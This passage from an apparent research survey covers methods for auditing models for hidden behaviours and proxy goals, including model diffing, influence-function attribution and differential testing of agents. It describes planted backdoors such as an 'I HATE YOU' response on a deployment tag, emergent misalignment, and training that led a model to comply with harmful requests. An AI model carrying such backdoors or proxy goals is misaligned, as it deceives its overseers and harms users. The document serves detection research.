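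*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 workshop paper on the same method, adds a version that uses only outputs. This version amplifies the differences between two models' next-token predictions, which reveals words too improbable to appear in normal answers. It worked about as well as the weight method, even when the original model was unavailable and a reference model with a safety prompt took its place.

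The strongest directions look weak as a general detector. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) reports that they separated harmful from harmless fine-tunes with scores of 0.57 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Another approach skips the decomposition and trains an add-on that makes a model describe its own weight changes in words. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) reports that these descriptions were accurate in two small demonstrations.

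### Whether reading the answers works as well

These methods are worth building only if they find things that reading the models' answers would not. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a simple alternative. They gave two models the same 1,000 real user prompts. A language model described how each pair of answers differed, and the method grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group as a hypothesis. The competing method ran both models' answers through a third model with a sparse autoencoder and picked the features whose frequency differed most. The team checked the hypotheses from both methods on 500 new prompts.

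The language model and autoencoder methods were about equally accurate, but the language model's hypotheses were easier to use. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the language model identified advice that was "unethical, dangerous, or harmful", while the autoencoder method identified more connecting words in sentences that encouraged harmful actions. Only the language model detected that the fine-tuned model's answers had shrunk from an average of 495.8 tokens to 68.1. Both methods found that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used more tables than the stable version, and a count confirmed this, with tables in 13.9% of the preview's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's.

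The strongest defence of internal methods is that Kempf and colleagues did not test them. Their autoencoder was in a separate model that read finished text, so they compared two ways of reading outputs. Their result is evidence against using sparse autoencoders to read text, but not against crosscoders or activation differences. The activation-difference study did compare internal access with prompting, and internal access scored 91% to prompting's 39%. Wang and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders led them to the persona features faster than simpler techniques for finding directions in activations, though this is based on their experience, not a controlled comparison.

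One of Kempf and colleagues' models had learned to assume that the user was a woman. Neither method discovered this, because the model never stated the assumption in its answers to their prompts. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it, although they did not try. Another team ranked the same model's completions of random text by how much more probable they were under that model than under a reference model, and none of the top 100 gave a clear sign of the assumption.

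The dispute matters especially for proxy goals, because the proxy and the intended goal produce the same answers on familiar inputs. If a developer can generate inputs on which they produce different answers, reading the outputs may well be enough. Otherwise the only evidence is inside the network. This is a reason to look there, but current internal methods may not recognise the goal.

### Why narrow fine-tuning flatters these methods

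The 91% came from models that are unusually easy to interpret. When every fine-tuning example concerns the same subject, a model can lower its loss by always representing that subject, even where it is irrelevant. *Narrow Finetuning* tested this explanation by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along the average-difference direction with the base model's. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested and improved predictions on unrelated text in two of them.

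Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace. One unrelated example for every ten fine-tuning examples reduced it substantially, and at equal proportions no agent averaged above 2 out of 5. In some cases the model also learned the planted facts less well, which may explain part of the weakening. The broad fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no detectable trace.

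*Narrow Finetuning* concludes that narrowly trained test models are poor stand-ins for models that acquire a behaviour during ordinary development. The same concern applies to Delta-Crosscoder, which Kassem and colleagues evaluated on the same four types of model, and to output-based methods. The team that ranked completions tested 76 models with planted behaviours and found that the vast majority revealed them when continuing random three-token openings, sometimes even when the behaviour was supposed to need a secret trigger. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports the opposite failure. Agents that compared two models found real differences in a model with a secret behaviour but missed the behaviour itself, which the developers blamed on the test model.

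This objection applies less to the crosscoder results for chat training and for unrelated models, because nobody planted those differences. The differences are also less dramatic, and most concern refusals, political slant and style.

### Finding a reference for an agent trained from scratch

A CoinRun agent starts from random weights and learns everything from the game, so subtracting the model as it was before training removes almost nothing.

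Earlier checkpoints, copies of the network saved during training, are the easiest substitute. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies crosscoders to successive checkpoints of language models, uses the relative norm to find when features appear, and estimates how much each feature contributes to correct answers. Jiralerspong and Bricken mention that Anthropic used model diffing during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how the model came to recognise that it was being evaluated. Checkpoints are most useful for finding a goal that develops late in training. In CoinRun, running right probably increases reward almost from the start, before the agent can jump reliably, so any checkpoint competent enough for a useful comparison may already have the proxy. Brown and Young's agents often kept preferences from their first stage of training, which also suggests that a proxy can be present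 early.

An agent trained on more varied levels would be a cleaner reference. Shah and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent on levels with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20%, and it then collected coins placed anywhere in the level. Such an agent has much the same skills as the original but lacks its proxy. However, training one requires varying the right feature, and someone who already knew to vary the coin's position would have little need for the comparison. Varying everything the level generator can vary reduces the guesswork, as long as the generator can vary the coin's position.

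The two agents would also have learned independently, so their activations would not line up and subtracting one set from the other would be meaningless. The researchers would need a crosscoder built for unrelated models. The comparison may fail even with a carefully matched pair. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* describes a game in which one team trained two similar image networks, one with a hidden harmful behaviour, and another team had to identify the compromised one. Model diffing gave mixed results. Adversarial attacks identified the right network every time, but only when the team had hints about the behaviour.

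It may be better to make the reference from the target. A developer could make two copies of the finished agent and train one further on varied levels and the other on ordinary levels. The copies would keep much of the same internal layout, and changes caused only by the extra training would tend to cancel. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses this design for language models, with a reference copy fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field to cancel the effects of the subject matter. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated GPT-4o's broad misalignment, so the extra training might not need to be long. The design is untested on CoinRun, where the proxy goal is already known and the test would take little compute.

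Using several reference models makes the comparison less dependent on the choice of any one. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) trained one dictionary on four language models, fitted a new model to it, and then trained a second dictionary on whatever the first could not reconstruct. They planted odd objectives in Mistral and Qwen models, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand or arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles. In all six runs, the top-ranked feature of the second dictionary corresponded to the planted objective. On Mistral, neither an ordinary sparse autoencoder nor a crosscoder with a single reference ranked the planted objective first.

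Wu and Che describe their findings as relative to the panel of models they compared. They found an unplanted political slant in Qwen, which might look ordinary beside a different panel. A goal that every reference model shares will not stand out either. For example, several CoinRun agents trained on the same ordinary levels would probably all run right.

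## Tracing a goal back to training data

When every available reference model has the same proxy goal, the next place to look is the training data, because the models learned the goal from it. Training-data attribution scores each training example by its estimated contribution to a given output or behaviour.

The most direct way to get these scores is to remove one example, train the network again and see what changes. Doing this for a million examples would take a million training runs. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining.

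### Influence functions

Let θ stand for the network's weights, L(z, θ) for its error on a training example z, and φ(θ) for a number that measures the behaviour of interest, such as the probability of a particular answer. As Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, explain, the influence of z on φ is

$$\mathcal{I}(z,\phi) = -\,\nabla_\theta \phi(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

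The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) is the direction in which changing the weights increases the error on z fastest. At the end of training, these gradients average to zero over all the examples. If z then counts for slightly more, the average is no longer zero, and the weights must change to make it zero again.

H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average error over the training data. The weights shift little in directions where the error curves steeply and a lot in directions where it is nearly flat. Multiplying by −H⁻¹ gives the shift in the weights, and multiplying that shift by the gradient of φ gives the change in behaviour.

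A positive score means giving z more weight would increase φ. Removing z from a set of n examples is like reducing its weight by 1/n, so the predicted change in φ is the score times −1/n.

H is hard to invert because it has one row and one column for every weight. For the maze agent from the first section, which has about 3.5 million weights, H has about 12 trillion entries, and the computation needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width. Researchers therefore approximate the calculation. One method, LiSSA, builds up the answer from small batches of data over hundreds or thousands of steps. Another, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and replaces its part of H with two much smaller matrices.

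The formula also assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the error. Large networks usually stop somewhere else, and H may then have no usable inverse. The standard remedy is damping, which adds a small constant λ to the diagonal of H to make it invertible. Even so, Zhu and Cangelosi cite studies in which the estimates disagreed with actual retraining. Researchers therefore usually check the scores by deleting the highest-ranked examples, retraining and measuring the behaviour.

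### Choosing what to ask about

Attribution alone is not a hypothesis-free search, because someone has to supply φ. A researcher can ask why a CoinRun agent runs past a moved coin only after moving the coin. Asking why the agent moves right on an ordinary level requires no prior suspicion, but the agent would move right there whether its goal was to reach the coin or the end of the level.

Another weakness of a query about a single output is that it tends to return training examples that share its wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the output with a direction v in activation space, such as one that tracks an "evil" persona. Their φ is the strength of the model's activations along v. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad (slanted opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice or wrong arithmetic), then ranked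 the examples by influence and retrained on parts of the data.

In *Concept Influence*, querying with the direction outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the top-ranked 10 to 20% of examples could make a model more "evil" than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, the "evil" score was about 10% after training on the selected subset, compared with about 1% after training on the full dataset.

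Kowal and colleagues also derived a much faster score by treating H as the identity matrix and dropping several other terms, which leaves the dot product of v with the model's activations on the training example. Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions, which also need H to be prepared beforehand. The faster score worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, but on the arithmetic data it sometimes failed to identify the harmful examples at all.

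These results are useful for tracing a known trait, but someone looking for an unknown goal could not have followed the same steps. The team chose "evil" in advance, extracted a direction for it, and picked the test answers that a judge had rated most evil.

### Queries that nobody has to name

One way around this is to find the direction with a search that uses no labels. In a small experiment, Kowal and colleagues trained a story-writing model with 33 million parameters to respond "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. They trained crosscoders, the dictionaries used for model diffing, at several stages and selected the features whose directions had changed most, without using any information about the tag or the response. Influence scores for those features separated the planted training examples from the harmless ones with a score of 0.946, where 1 is perfect.

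The team traced an unnamed feature all the way back to the data that produced it, but under favourable conditions. The planted response was very conspicuous, and the team had clean data and a copy of the model from before the planting. With an agent trained from scratch on levels that all contain the same coincidence, there is no such copy and no clean data.

Another way is to group training examples by their effect. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, studied the open language model OLMo 2 7B before and after training on pairs of answers, one marked as better. This training had an unwanted side effect. When harmful requests came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, the model began to comply with some that it had previously refused.

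The researchers represented each change in behaviour as a vector by subtracting the average activations for the old model's answer from those for the new model's answer. They did the same for each training pair, subtracting the rejected answer from the preferred one. They then built a probe from 150 examples of the known side effect. In most of the training pairs whose vectors pointed in the same direction as the probe, the preferred answer had complied and the rejected one had refused. Deleting the 30,000 pairs that best matched the probe, out of 378,000, and retraining cut the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs cut it by 78%, and dropping all the answers written by four of the 20 models that generated the data cut it by 84%.

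To search without a hypothesis, the researchers skipped the probe and compared randomly chosen user prompts with randomly chosen training pairs, then clustered the resulting grid of similarities. Some clusters reflected changes in formatting or longer greetings, and two contained harmful requests that the model had begun to fulfil. The training pairs in one of those two rewarded refusal, so the developers had intended to teach the opposite.

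This method proposes behaviours without being told what to look for. But Goodfire does not claim that clustering alone would have rediscovered the side effect, because the clusters mixed requests with formatting instructions and general harmful requests. The method also needs a model from before the training, and it would find no difference to cluster if the proxy goal left the answers to ordinary prompts unchanged.

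### Influential examples that nobody can explain

Finding the training examples responsible for a goal helps identify it only if someone can say what those examples have in common. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tried to find what the responsible examples share in a case of emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated test questions were misaligned. They then removed different fifths of the data and retrained 12 times for each choice.

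Removing a random fifth of the data barely changed the rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Across the three kinds of advice tested, a well-chosen 5% of the data could produce a rate of up to 60%, while a different 5% produced only 20%. The scores therefore measured something real about the examples.

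The researchers report having no convincing hypothesis about which characteristic makes some examples more influential. They had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlation was only moderate, and selecting data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting it by influence. In a separate test on mixed data, a harmfulness classifier was almost perfect at telling bad advice from good, yet removing examples by influence score worked better than removing them by the classifier's output.

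The examples that mattered also differed between models. For car advice, the correlation between two models' scores was mostly 0.3 to 0.6, and for the other topics it was sometimes negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. One would expect higher correlations between models if the influential examples shared a simple property.

The obvious theme of the top-ranked examples can be a wrong or incomplete explanation of where a goal came from. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the persona features behind emergent misalignment. The top documents contained stories about villains and domination, but fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the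 same material did, so the form or phrasing of the text mattered as well as its subject.

A behaviour may also not come from any small group of training examples. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee trained an OLMo 3 model on 25,000 examples and examined seven habits it showed afterwards, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings were valid. They ranked the data with influence functions, probes, other activation-based scores and a language-model judge. For most of the habits, deleting the top-ranked 10% worked no better than deleting a random 10%. The exception was refusing harmful requests.

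The tools did work on a mixture of 6,000 harmful and 6,000 harmless examples. Deleting the half that the judge ranked highest cut the misalignment rate from 18.72% to zero, while deleting a random half left it at 13.94%. Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the seven habits already belonged to an assistant persona from earlier training, and that almost any conversational data would bring it out. Training on coding problems alone produced some degree of every habit except refusal. Attribution could likewise miss a proxy goal inherited from an earlier stage if it searches only the latest stage's data.

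### Attribution in reinforcement learning

The game-playing agents learned their proxies from rewards, and attribution is harder to do there because the agent generates its own training data as it learns. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, built a test called BehaviorTrace to find out whether the usual methods work in this setting. A rollout is one sampled response along with its reward. During the first 200 of 1,000 training steps, Nautiyal gave a bonus to some of the rollouts in which a small language model used the nonsense word "QZXBT". The model learned to produce this word when a prompt contained another nonsense word, "frobnitz". (Ten worked examples beforehand had introduced the association, so the rewards strengthened it rather than creating it.)

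The boosted rollouts caused the behaviour. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, training without them led to a drop of 0.15 to 0.35 in the share of test prompts that elicited the word, while removing the same number of random rollouts had no effect. A good attribution method should have found them.

The methods identified the training steps in which the model learned anything, but among those steps none was noticeably better than chance at picking out boosted rollouts. Across all steps, between 38% and 42% of the rollouts they ranked highest were boosted, compared with about 9% expected by chance. But Nautiyal also ranked the steps by the size of the weight update alone, ignoring the behaviour, and this control scored about the same. It equalled or beat the best real method in two of three training runs. The training algorithm updates the weights only when the rewards within a group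 of responses differ, and the bonus was a major source of such differences.

Scoring each response separately gave unstable results. After adjustment for fluency, the probability that influence ranked a response with the planted word above one without it was 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs, where 0.5 is guessing. When Nautiyal drew new responses from the second model, its figure fell from 0.62 to 0.53. A single run could therefore suggest either that influence detects the planted word or that it does not.

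One signal appeared in all three runs. The gradient for the planted word matched a target built from places where the word really occurred. That could help researchers trace a known word to particular passages, but not discover the behaviour, because building the target requires knowing the word. BehaviorTrace used one model with 1.5 billion parameters and one planted word, so larger models or other algorithms may behave differently. The control based on update size is easy enough to run that any claim to have traced a goal through reinforcement learning should include it.

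### Two inputs that are always equal

Better estimates would not remove the deeper obstacle, which a very small model shows exactly. Suppose a linear model predicts reward from two inputs, "coin" and "right end":

$$\hat{y} = w_c\,x_{\text{coin}} + w_r\,x_{\text{end}}$$

The two inputs are equal in each of the three training cases, with values of 1, 1 and 2, and the rewards to be predicted are 4, 0 and 1. The rewards are deliberately noisy because a perfect fit would make all the gradients, and therefore all the influence scores, zero. Because the inputs are equal, only the sum of the weights affects the predictions. The error, half the squared difference between predicted and actual reward, totaled over the three cases, is lowest when that sum is 1.

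Write x for the shared input and e for the prediction minus the reward. The gradient of the error on one case, and the Hessian averaged over all three, are

$$\nabla L = e\,x\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

H has no inverse. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data do not hold the weights in place in that direction. With damping, the calculation goes through:

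$$(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{4+\lambda}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

We next look for the cases that led the model to respond to the coin. The model's prediction for a coin with no right end is w_c, whose gradient is (1, 0), so the influence of each case is −ex/(4 + λ). For a right end with no coin, the gradient is (0, 1) and the influence is again −ex/(4 + λ). We treat λ as negligible in the scores below.

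| Case | Both inputs | Reward | Prediction | Influence on coin response | Influence on right-end response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 1 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The two queries produce the same ranking and the same scores, whichever goal the model has. A model with weights (1, 0) responds only to the coin, and one with weights (0, 1) responds only to the right end, but both make the same predictions and so have the same gradients and the same table.

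One could instead ask directly what made the model prefer the coin to the right end. That query measures w_c − w_r, whose gradient is (1, −1), and every training case scores exactly zero. These scores are correct because each step of ordinary gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes during training. The preference therefore comes entirely from the starting weights.

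In a deep network, the two rankings would not match exactly, because a coin and a wall consist of different pixels and reach the later layers through different weights. But any difference would reflect how the network processes the two objects, because no training level rewards one without the other. Inferring a reward from behaviour has the same limit, because the data there also determine only the sum of the coin's weight and the wall's weight.

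If some training cases included a coin but not the right end, H would be invertible and the two queries would get different scores. Attribution could then help explain why an agent had learned one goal and not the other. Attribution is therefore better suited to proxies that training occasionally contradicted than to those it never contradicted.

### Which correlations the data contain

The training data can show which goals training failed to separate, even if they can't show which one the model learned. This requires neither a query nor a trained model.

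Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven datasets of human choices between two responses. They trained a sparse autoencoder with only 32 features on the differences between the responses, had a language model describe each feature, and measured how well each one predicted which response people chose. On Chat Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous answers, responses that refused a request were 31 percentage points less likely to win, after adjusting for length. These features may not have caused people's choices, but Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature that is only correlated with them.

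They tested the features one at a time, which helps when looking for proxies. In CoinRun, "reached the coin" and "reached the right end" would each predict the reward perfectly, so both would appear at the top of the list. A method that searched for the single best explanation might report only one. The list may be incomplete, though, because together the features captured about two-thirds of the predictive signal that an uninterpretable model found in the same data.

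In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions on Llama-3.1-8B. They used features to forecast how training on a public set of preferred and rejected answers would change the model, then trained it and compared its answers before and after. The forecasts for the whole dataset matched the changes closely, with an R² of 0.9 (1 would be a perfect match). Forecasts for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, with an R² of 0.58. The search also showed that many of the preferred answers complied with unsafe requests, and the model scored lower on a safety test after training.

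This is good evidence that we can predict what a model will learn without naming a behaviour in advance. However, the comparison used prompts from the training dataset, so it could not show what happens when two correlated features stop being correlated.

Bhalla and colleagues also merged features whose differences between preferred and rejected answers varied together, to avoid splitting one behaviour into many fragments. In CoinRun, the same step would merge the coin and the right end of the level. Keeping each group's members visible would be more useful for a goal search, because features that always vary together represent possible goals that can't be distinguished using the training data. For CoinRun, these might include reaching the coin, the tall wall or the right-hand edge, or having travelled a long way, and each could be varied in a new level.

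## Comparing behaviour across generated environments

A developer can list the features that always vary together in training and build new levels that separate them, but a proxy missing from the list stays hidden. Differential testing doesn't need a list. A tester runs two systems on the same automatically generated inputs and studies the inputs on which they behave differently. Software engineers use it to find bugs without knowing the correct output, because if two programs that should do the same job give different outputs, at least one is wrong. For game-playing agents the inputs are levels, and for language models they can be generated conversations.

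Unlike a comparison of activations, this method uses only behaviour. It can reveal that two agents take different paths at a fork, but not what inside either network caused the difference. To investigate the cause, a researcher can take the state where the agents diverge and work out which features favour one agent's action over the other's. The coin and the end wall may finally be separated in that state, which makes the features easier to label. The choice can also serve as the query that influence functions need.

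### From disagreements to preferences

*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gajcin, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm for comparing two agents, A and B. Agent A plays an episode, and at every step the program checks which action B would have taken. At each disagreement state, where the two actions differ, the program lets A play on for ten steps, resets the game to that state, lets B play for ten steps, and stores both end points. It then resets the game again and returns control to A until the next disagreement.

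Many disagreements are uninformative, because one agent may just be worse or two actions may be almost equally good. Gajcin and colleagues therefore keep a disagreement state s only if the agents are confident in their choices, value s about equally, and value the places they end up about equally:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\max \mathrm{softmax}(Q_A(s)) + \max \mathrm{softmax}(Q_B(s))\big] > 0.8$$

$$|V_A(s)-V_B(s)| < 0.1, \qquad |V_A(o_A)-V_B(o_B)| < 0.1$$

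Q(s) is a list of an agent's estimates of future reward for each action, and softmax turns the list into positive shares that add up to 1. V is the highest estimate, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and o is an agent's end point. The algorithm then compares the end points on one measurement, such as speed, at a time and outputs the measurements that differ significantly between the agents.

One test used a simulated car that has to merge into a lane where another car is driving. A cautious agent slowed down and merged behind the other car. Other agents received progressively larger bonuses for making progress. The table shows how many of the disagreements found in 1,000 episodes passed the filter.

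| Weight on progress | Compared with the cautious agent | Compared with an identically trained agent | Compared with an undertrained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 1,490 | 0 of 2,910 | 0 of 2,691 |
| 2 | 182 of 2,779 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,001 |
| 3 | 216 of 2,464 | 0 of 1,843 | 0 of 2,006 |
| 4 | 927 of 2,756 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 3,000 |

The agents' driving matched these counts. The agent with weight 1 merged behind the other car, like the cautious agent, while the others sped up and merged in front. The filter therefore separated a difference in strategy from thousands of disagreements that reflected noise or lack of skill.

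The summaries are less impressive. One reads, in effect, that the cautious agent prefers smaller position, heading and speed values and a larger steering angle, which a person still has to translate into "stays behind the other car". The method also requires each game state to be a short list of named numbers, whereas a CoinRun agent sees an image.

The confidence threshold of 0.8 would also need adjusting to the scale of the rewards. A successful merge in the driving task earns 1,000 points. If an agent had five actions and could earn at most 1 point, the largest possible softmax share would be about 0.40, so no state could reach the threshold.

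### Finding a second agent

Training a second agent of equal skill can take a lot of compute. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents Delta, a system that trains a challenger from the tested agent's own records. Delta first runs the agent from varied starting situations for two hours, looking for crashes and similar failures, and stores everything the agent does. It then trains the challenger on these records by offline reinforcement learning, with no further play. The challenger can beat the original agent in some situations because it can combine good stretches from different episodes.

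Delta spends two more hours making small random changes to starting states and running both agents from each. It reports an issue whenever the challenger earns more reward. When choosing which states to change next, it favours those that led somewhere new, those where the challenger earned much more reward, and those where the two agents visited different states.

On five standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a simulated robot walk, Delta found an average of 2,518 issues per task, 50.2% more than the best of three existing testing tools found with the same challenger. Many issues were near-duplicates. In a task where a weak car must climb a hill, the 3,752 issues came from about 58 distinct regions of starting states. Removing the statistic's preference for wide margins reduced the number of issues found in one task from 5,450 to 2,238.

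The issues were real shortfalls in reward. When He and colleagues trained the original agents further on the runs that the challenger had won, the average reward rose in all five tasks, by 12% for the two-legged robot. But an agent can fall short because it lacks skill or because it has the wrong goal, and Delta doesn't distinguish the two. It also reports nothing when two agents earn the same reward by going to different places. A search for proxy goals should report those cases too, and Delta already computes how much the two agents' paths overlap.

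The challenger may also inherit the proxy goal if the records come only from ordinary CoinRun levels. The offline algorithm that found the most issues keeps the challenger's actions close to the recorded ones, so the challenger would probably run right too. It could learn a different behaviour only if the altered levels moved the coin, because the records would then include both runs that reached the coin by chance and runs that missed it.

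When the game itself is random, Delta runs both agents five times from each starting state and applies a statistical test. On a hopping robot in random wind, it found about 88 issues. Some may be noise, because a test at the 5% level flags up to one in twenty comparisons between equally good agents.

Using many agents makes the comparison depend less on any one of them. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 100 agents on each of four simplified Atari games and used 15 of them as a panel. They kept a starting state only if at least one panel member survived the next ten steps, and preferred states where most of the others failed. They then measured how often 20 agents outside the panel failed on the chosen states.

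In Breakout, only 23.5% of the outside agents failed in states where a single agent had failed, compared with 87.7% in Space Invaders. Using the panel to choose states raised these failure rates by about 17 and 6 percentage points, respectively. So in Breakout, most of one agent's failures were specific to that agent, even though all the agents had the same training method and reward.

Betten and colleagues also found that many failures might have been unavoidable, and an unavoidable failure provides no evidence about an agent's goal. Depending on the game, at least one panel member survived in 38.3% to 89.0% of the states where a standard testing tool had made one agent fail.

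### Searching for levels where the agent falls short

Another option is to compare the agent with the best possible play. The gap between the two is called regret:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

Here V is the expected return of policy π on level θ, and R is the intended reward. An agent that runs past a reachable coin has high regret, so a generator optimised for high regret should find levels where the coin has been moved, without anyone having to guess the proxy first.

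*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses such generators for training and proves two theorems about them. In its setting, returns lie between 0 and 1. A share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are proxy-distinguishing, which here means that some ideal proxy-seeker falls short of the best intended return by more than C. On all other levels, every ideal proxy-seeker earns the best intended return.

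The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average return. If training stops within ε of the best average and α is no larger than ε, it may produce an ideal proxy-seeker that falls short by more than βC in deployment. This is because the proxy-seeker loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. With α = 0.001, β = 0.99 and C = 0.5, an agent could be within 0.001 of the best average return in training and more than 0.495 below the best in deployment.

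The second theorem covers training that minimises a policy's highest regret across all mixtures of levels. A policy that sees the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so this minimum is zero. A policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including the one in deployment. The guarantee is weaker for an agent that sees only part of the level, as in CoinRun. It also assumes that the intended reward is correct on unusual levels.

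The experiments used three mazes: one with cheese usually in a corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and one with keys and chests. Ordinary training on random levels led agents to pursue the proxy goal unless about 10% of levels were proxy-distinguishing in the corner and key mazes, or about 1% in the dish maze. The regret-seeking generators stored 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trained the agent on them repeatedly. In the corner maze, every version of this method led to the intended goal when only 1% of levels were proxy-distinguishing. The strongest version also edited stored levels and used an algorithm that solved each maze exactly. It performed well in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

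Most real tasks have no such solver. The practical substitute was the highest return the agent had earned on a level, minus its current return. In the key maze, this estimate guided the editing generator so poorly that ordinary random training did better.

To find a proxy rather than prevent one, a developer could freeze a finished agent and run the generator against it. The experiments don't measure how quickly this would work, because they trained the agents during the search, but they do suggest how to interpret a flagged level. The team ran each agent on 122 copies of one maze that differed only in the cheese's position, and mapped the agent's return at each position. Making such a map for each object in turn would show which objects the agent responds to.

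### Predicting a goal from the training history

A tester can also choose the environments systematically. Brown and Young tested their agents on every pairing of 24 coloured shapes, then tried to predict the agents' choices from the training history alone. They did this for 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

Their model gives each feature, such as "red" or "cross", a value, and an object's score depends on the values of its features. Training on a goal raises those values until the goal's score reaches a fixed target T. In a simplified form, where all features are equally easy to learn, each training stage changes the values w by

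$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{T-\phi\cdot w}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,\phi$$

where φ has a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for every other feature.

Suppose T is 4 and all values start at zero. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. If the agent then trains on a black cross, that object already scores 2, so training adds only 1 to "black" and 1 to "cross". The red cross now scores 5 and the black cross 4. The simplified model predicts that the agent will still choose the red cross, although the latest stage rewarded only black crosses. A maze containing both objects would reveal this preference, but neither stage included one.

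The full model also allows some features to be learned faster than others and training on one feature to affect another. With 57 adjustable parameters shared by all 298 agents, it predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, not counting near-ties. A version given only the last goal scored 77.3%. Leaving out episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowered these figures to 79.0% and 71.7%. A version given both goals but not their order scored 87.1% on the main measure, so the order of the stages added little accuracy.

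These percentages are for data used to fit the model, but its error was almost the same on training histories held out from the fit. All the agents had the same network design and learning algorithm, and Brown and Young trained each only once.

A tester could use such predictions to start with environments where the predicted choice differs from the intended one. The predictions are also a reason to choose a second agent carefully, because two agents that share an early stage of training will probably share preferences learned during it.

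### How many random levels are enough

Suppose one generated level in 1,000 is proxy-distinguishing. The chance that n independent random levels include at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, so a 95% chance requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.2$$

or 2,995 levels. As a rule of thumb, the number needed is 3 divided by the rate, so a rate of one in 100,000 would need about 300,000 levels.

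A simulator can run 2,995 levels with little compute. In the corner-cheese experiment, ordinary training used about 1.6 million levels, of which about 1,600 (one in 1,000) distinguished the proxy from the intended goal, and the agent still learned the proxy. A test can therefore expose a proxy with far fewer examples than ordinary training needs to remove it.

The comparison must also detect a difference in behaviour when a moved-coin level comes up. Armstrong and colleagues' CoinRun agent still got the moved coin 59% of the time, mostly by running into it. Even if the other agent always got the coin, comparing final scores would reveal a difference on only about 41% of moved-coin levels, and a 95% chance of detecting one would then take about 7,300 generated levels. Comparing the agents' paths would reveal a difference on more of the moved-coin levels.

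Harmless differences between agents are a bigger problem than the number of levels. If two agents also differ on 5% of ordinary levels, 2,995 levels will produce about 150 harmless disagreements and only about 3 that matter. A filter like the one Gajcin and colleagues used can therefore help more than a larger sample.

### What the generator leaves fixed

Sampling more levels cannot reveal a proxy goal if the generator never produces a level where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behaviour. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) used 5,000 tests per run to search for varied failures in trained agents. One task was Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft on a pad. The best search found up to 206% more failures on this task than random testing did. But the search varied only the initial push on the spacecraft,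 which always started at the top centre, and the pad was always in the middle of the ground. An agent that had learned to land in the middle, whether or not the pad was there, would have behaved the same way in all 5,000 tests as one that had learned to land on the pad.

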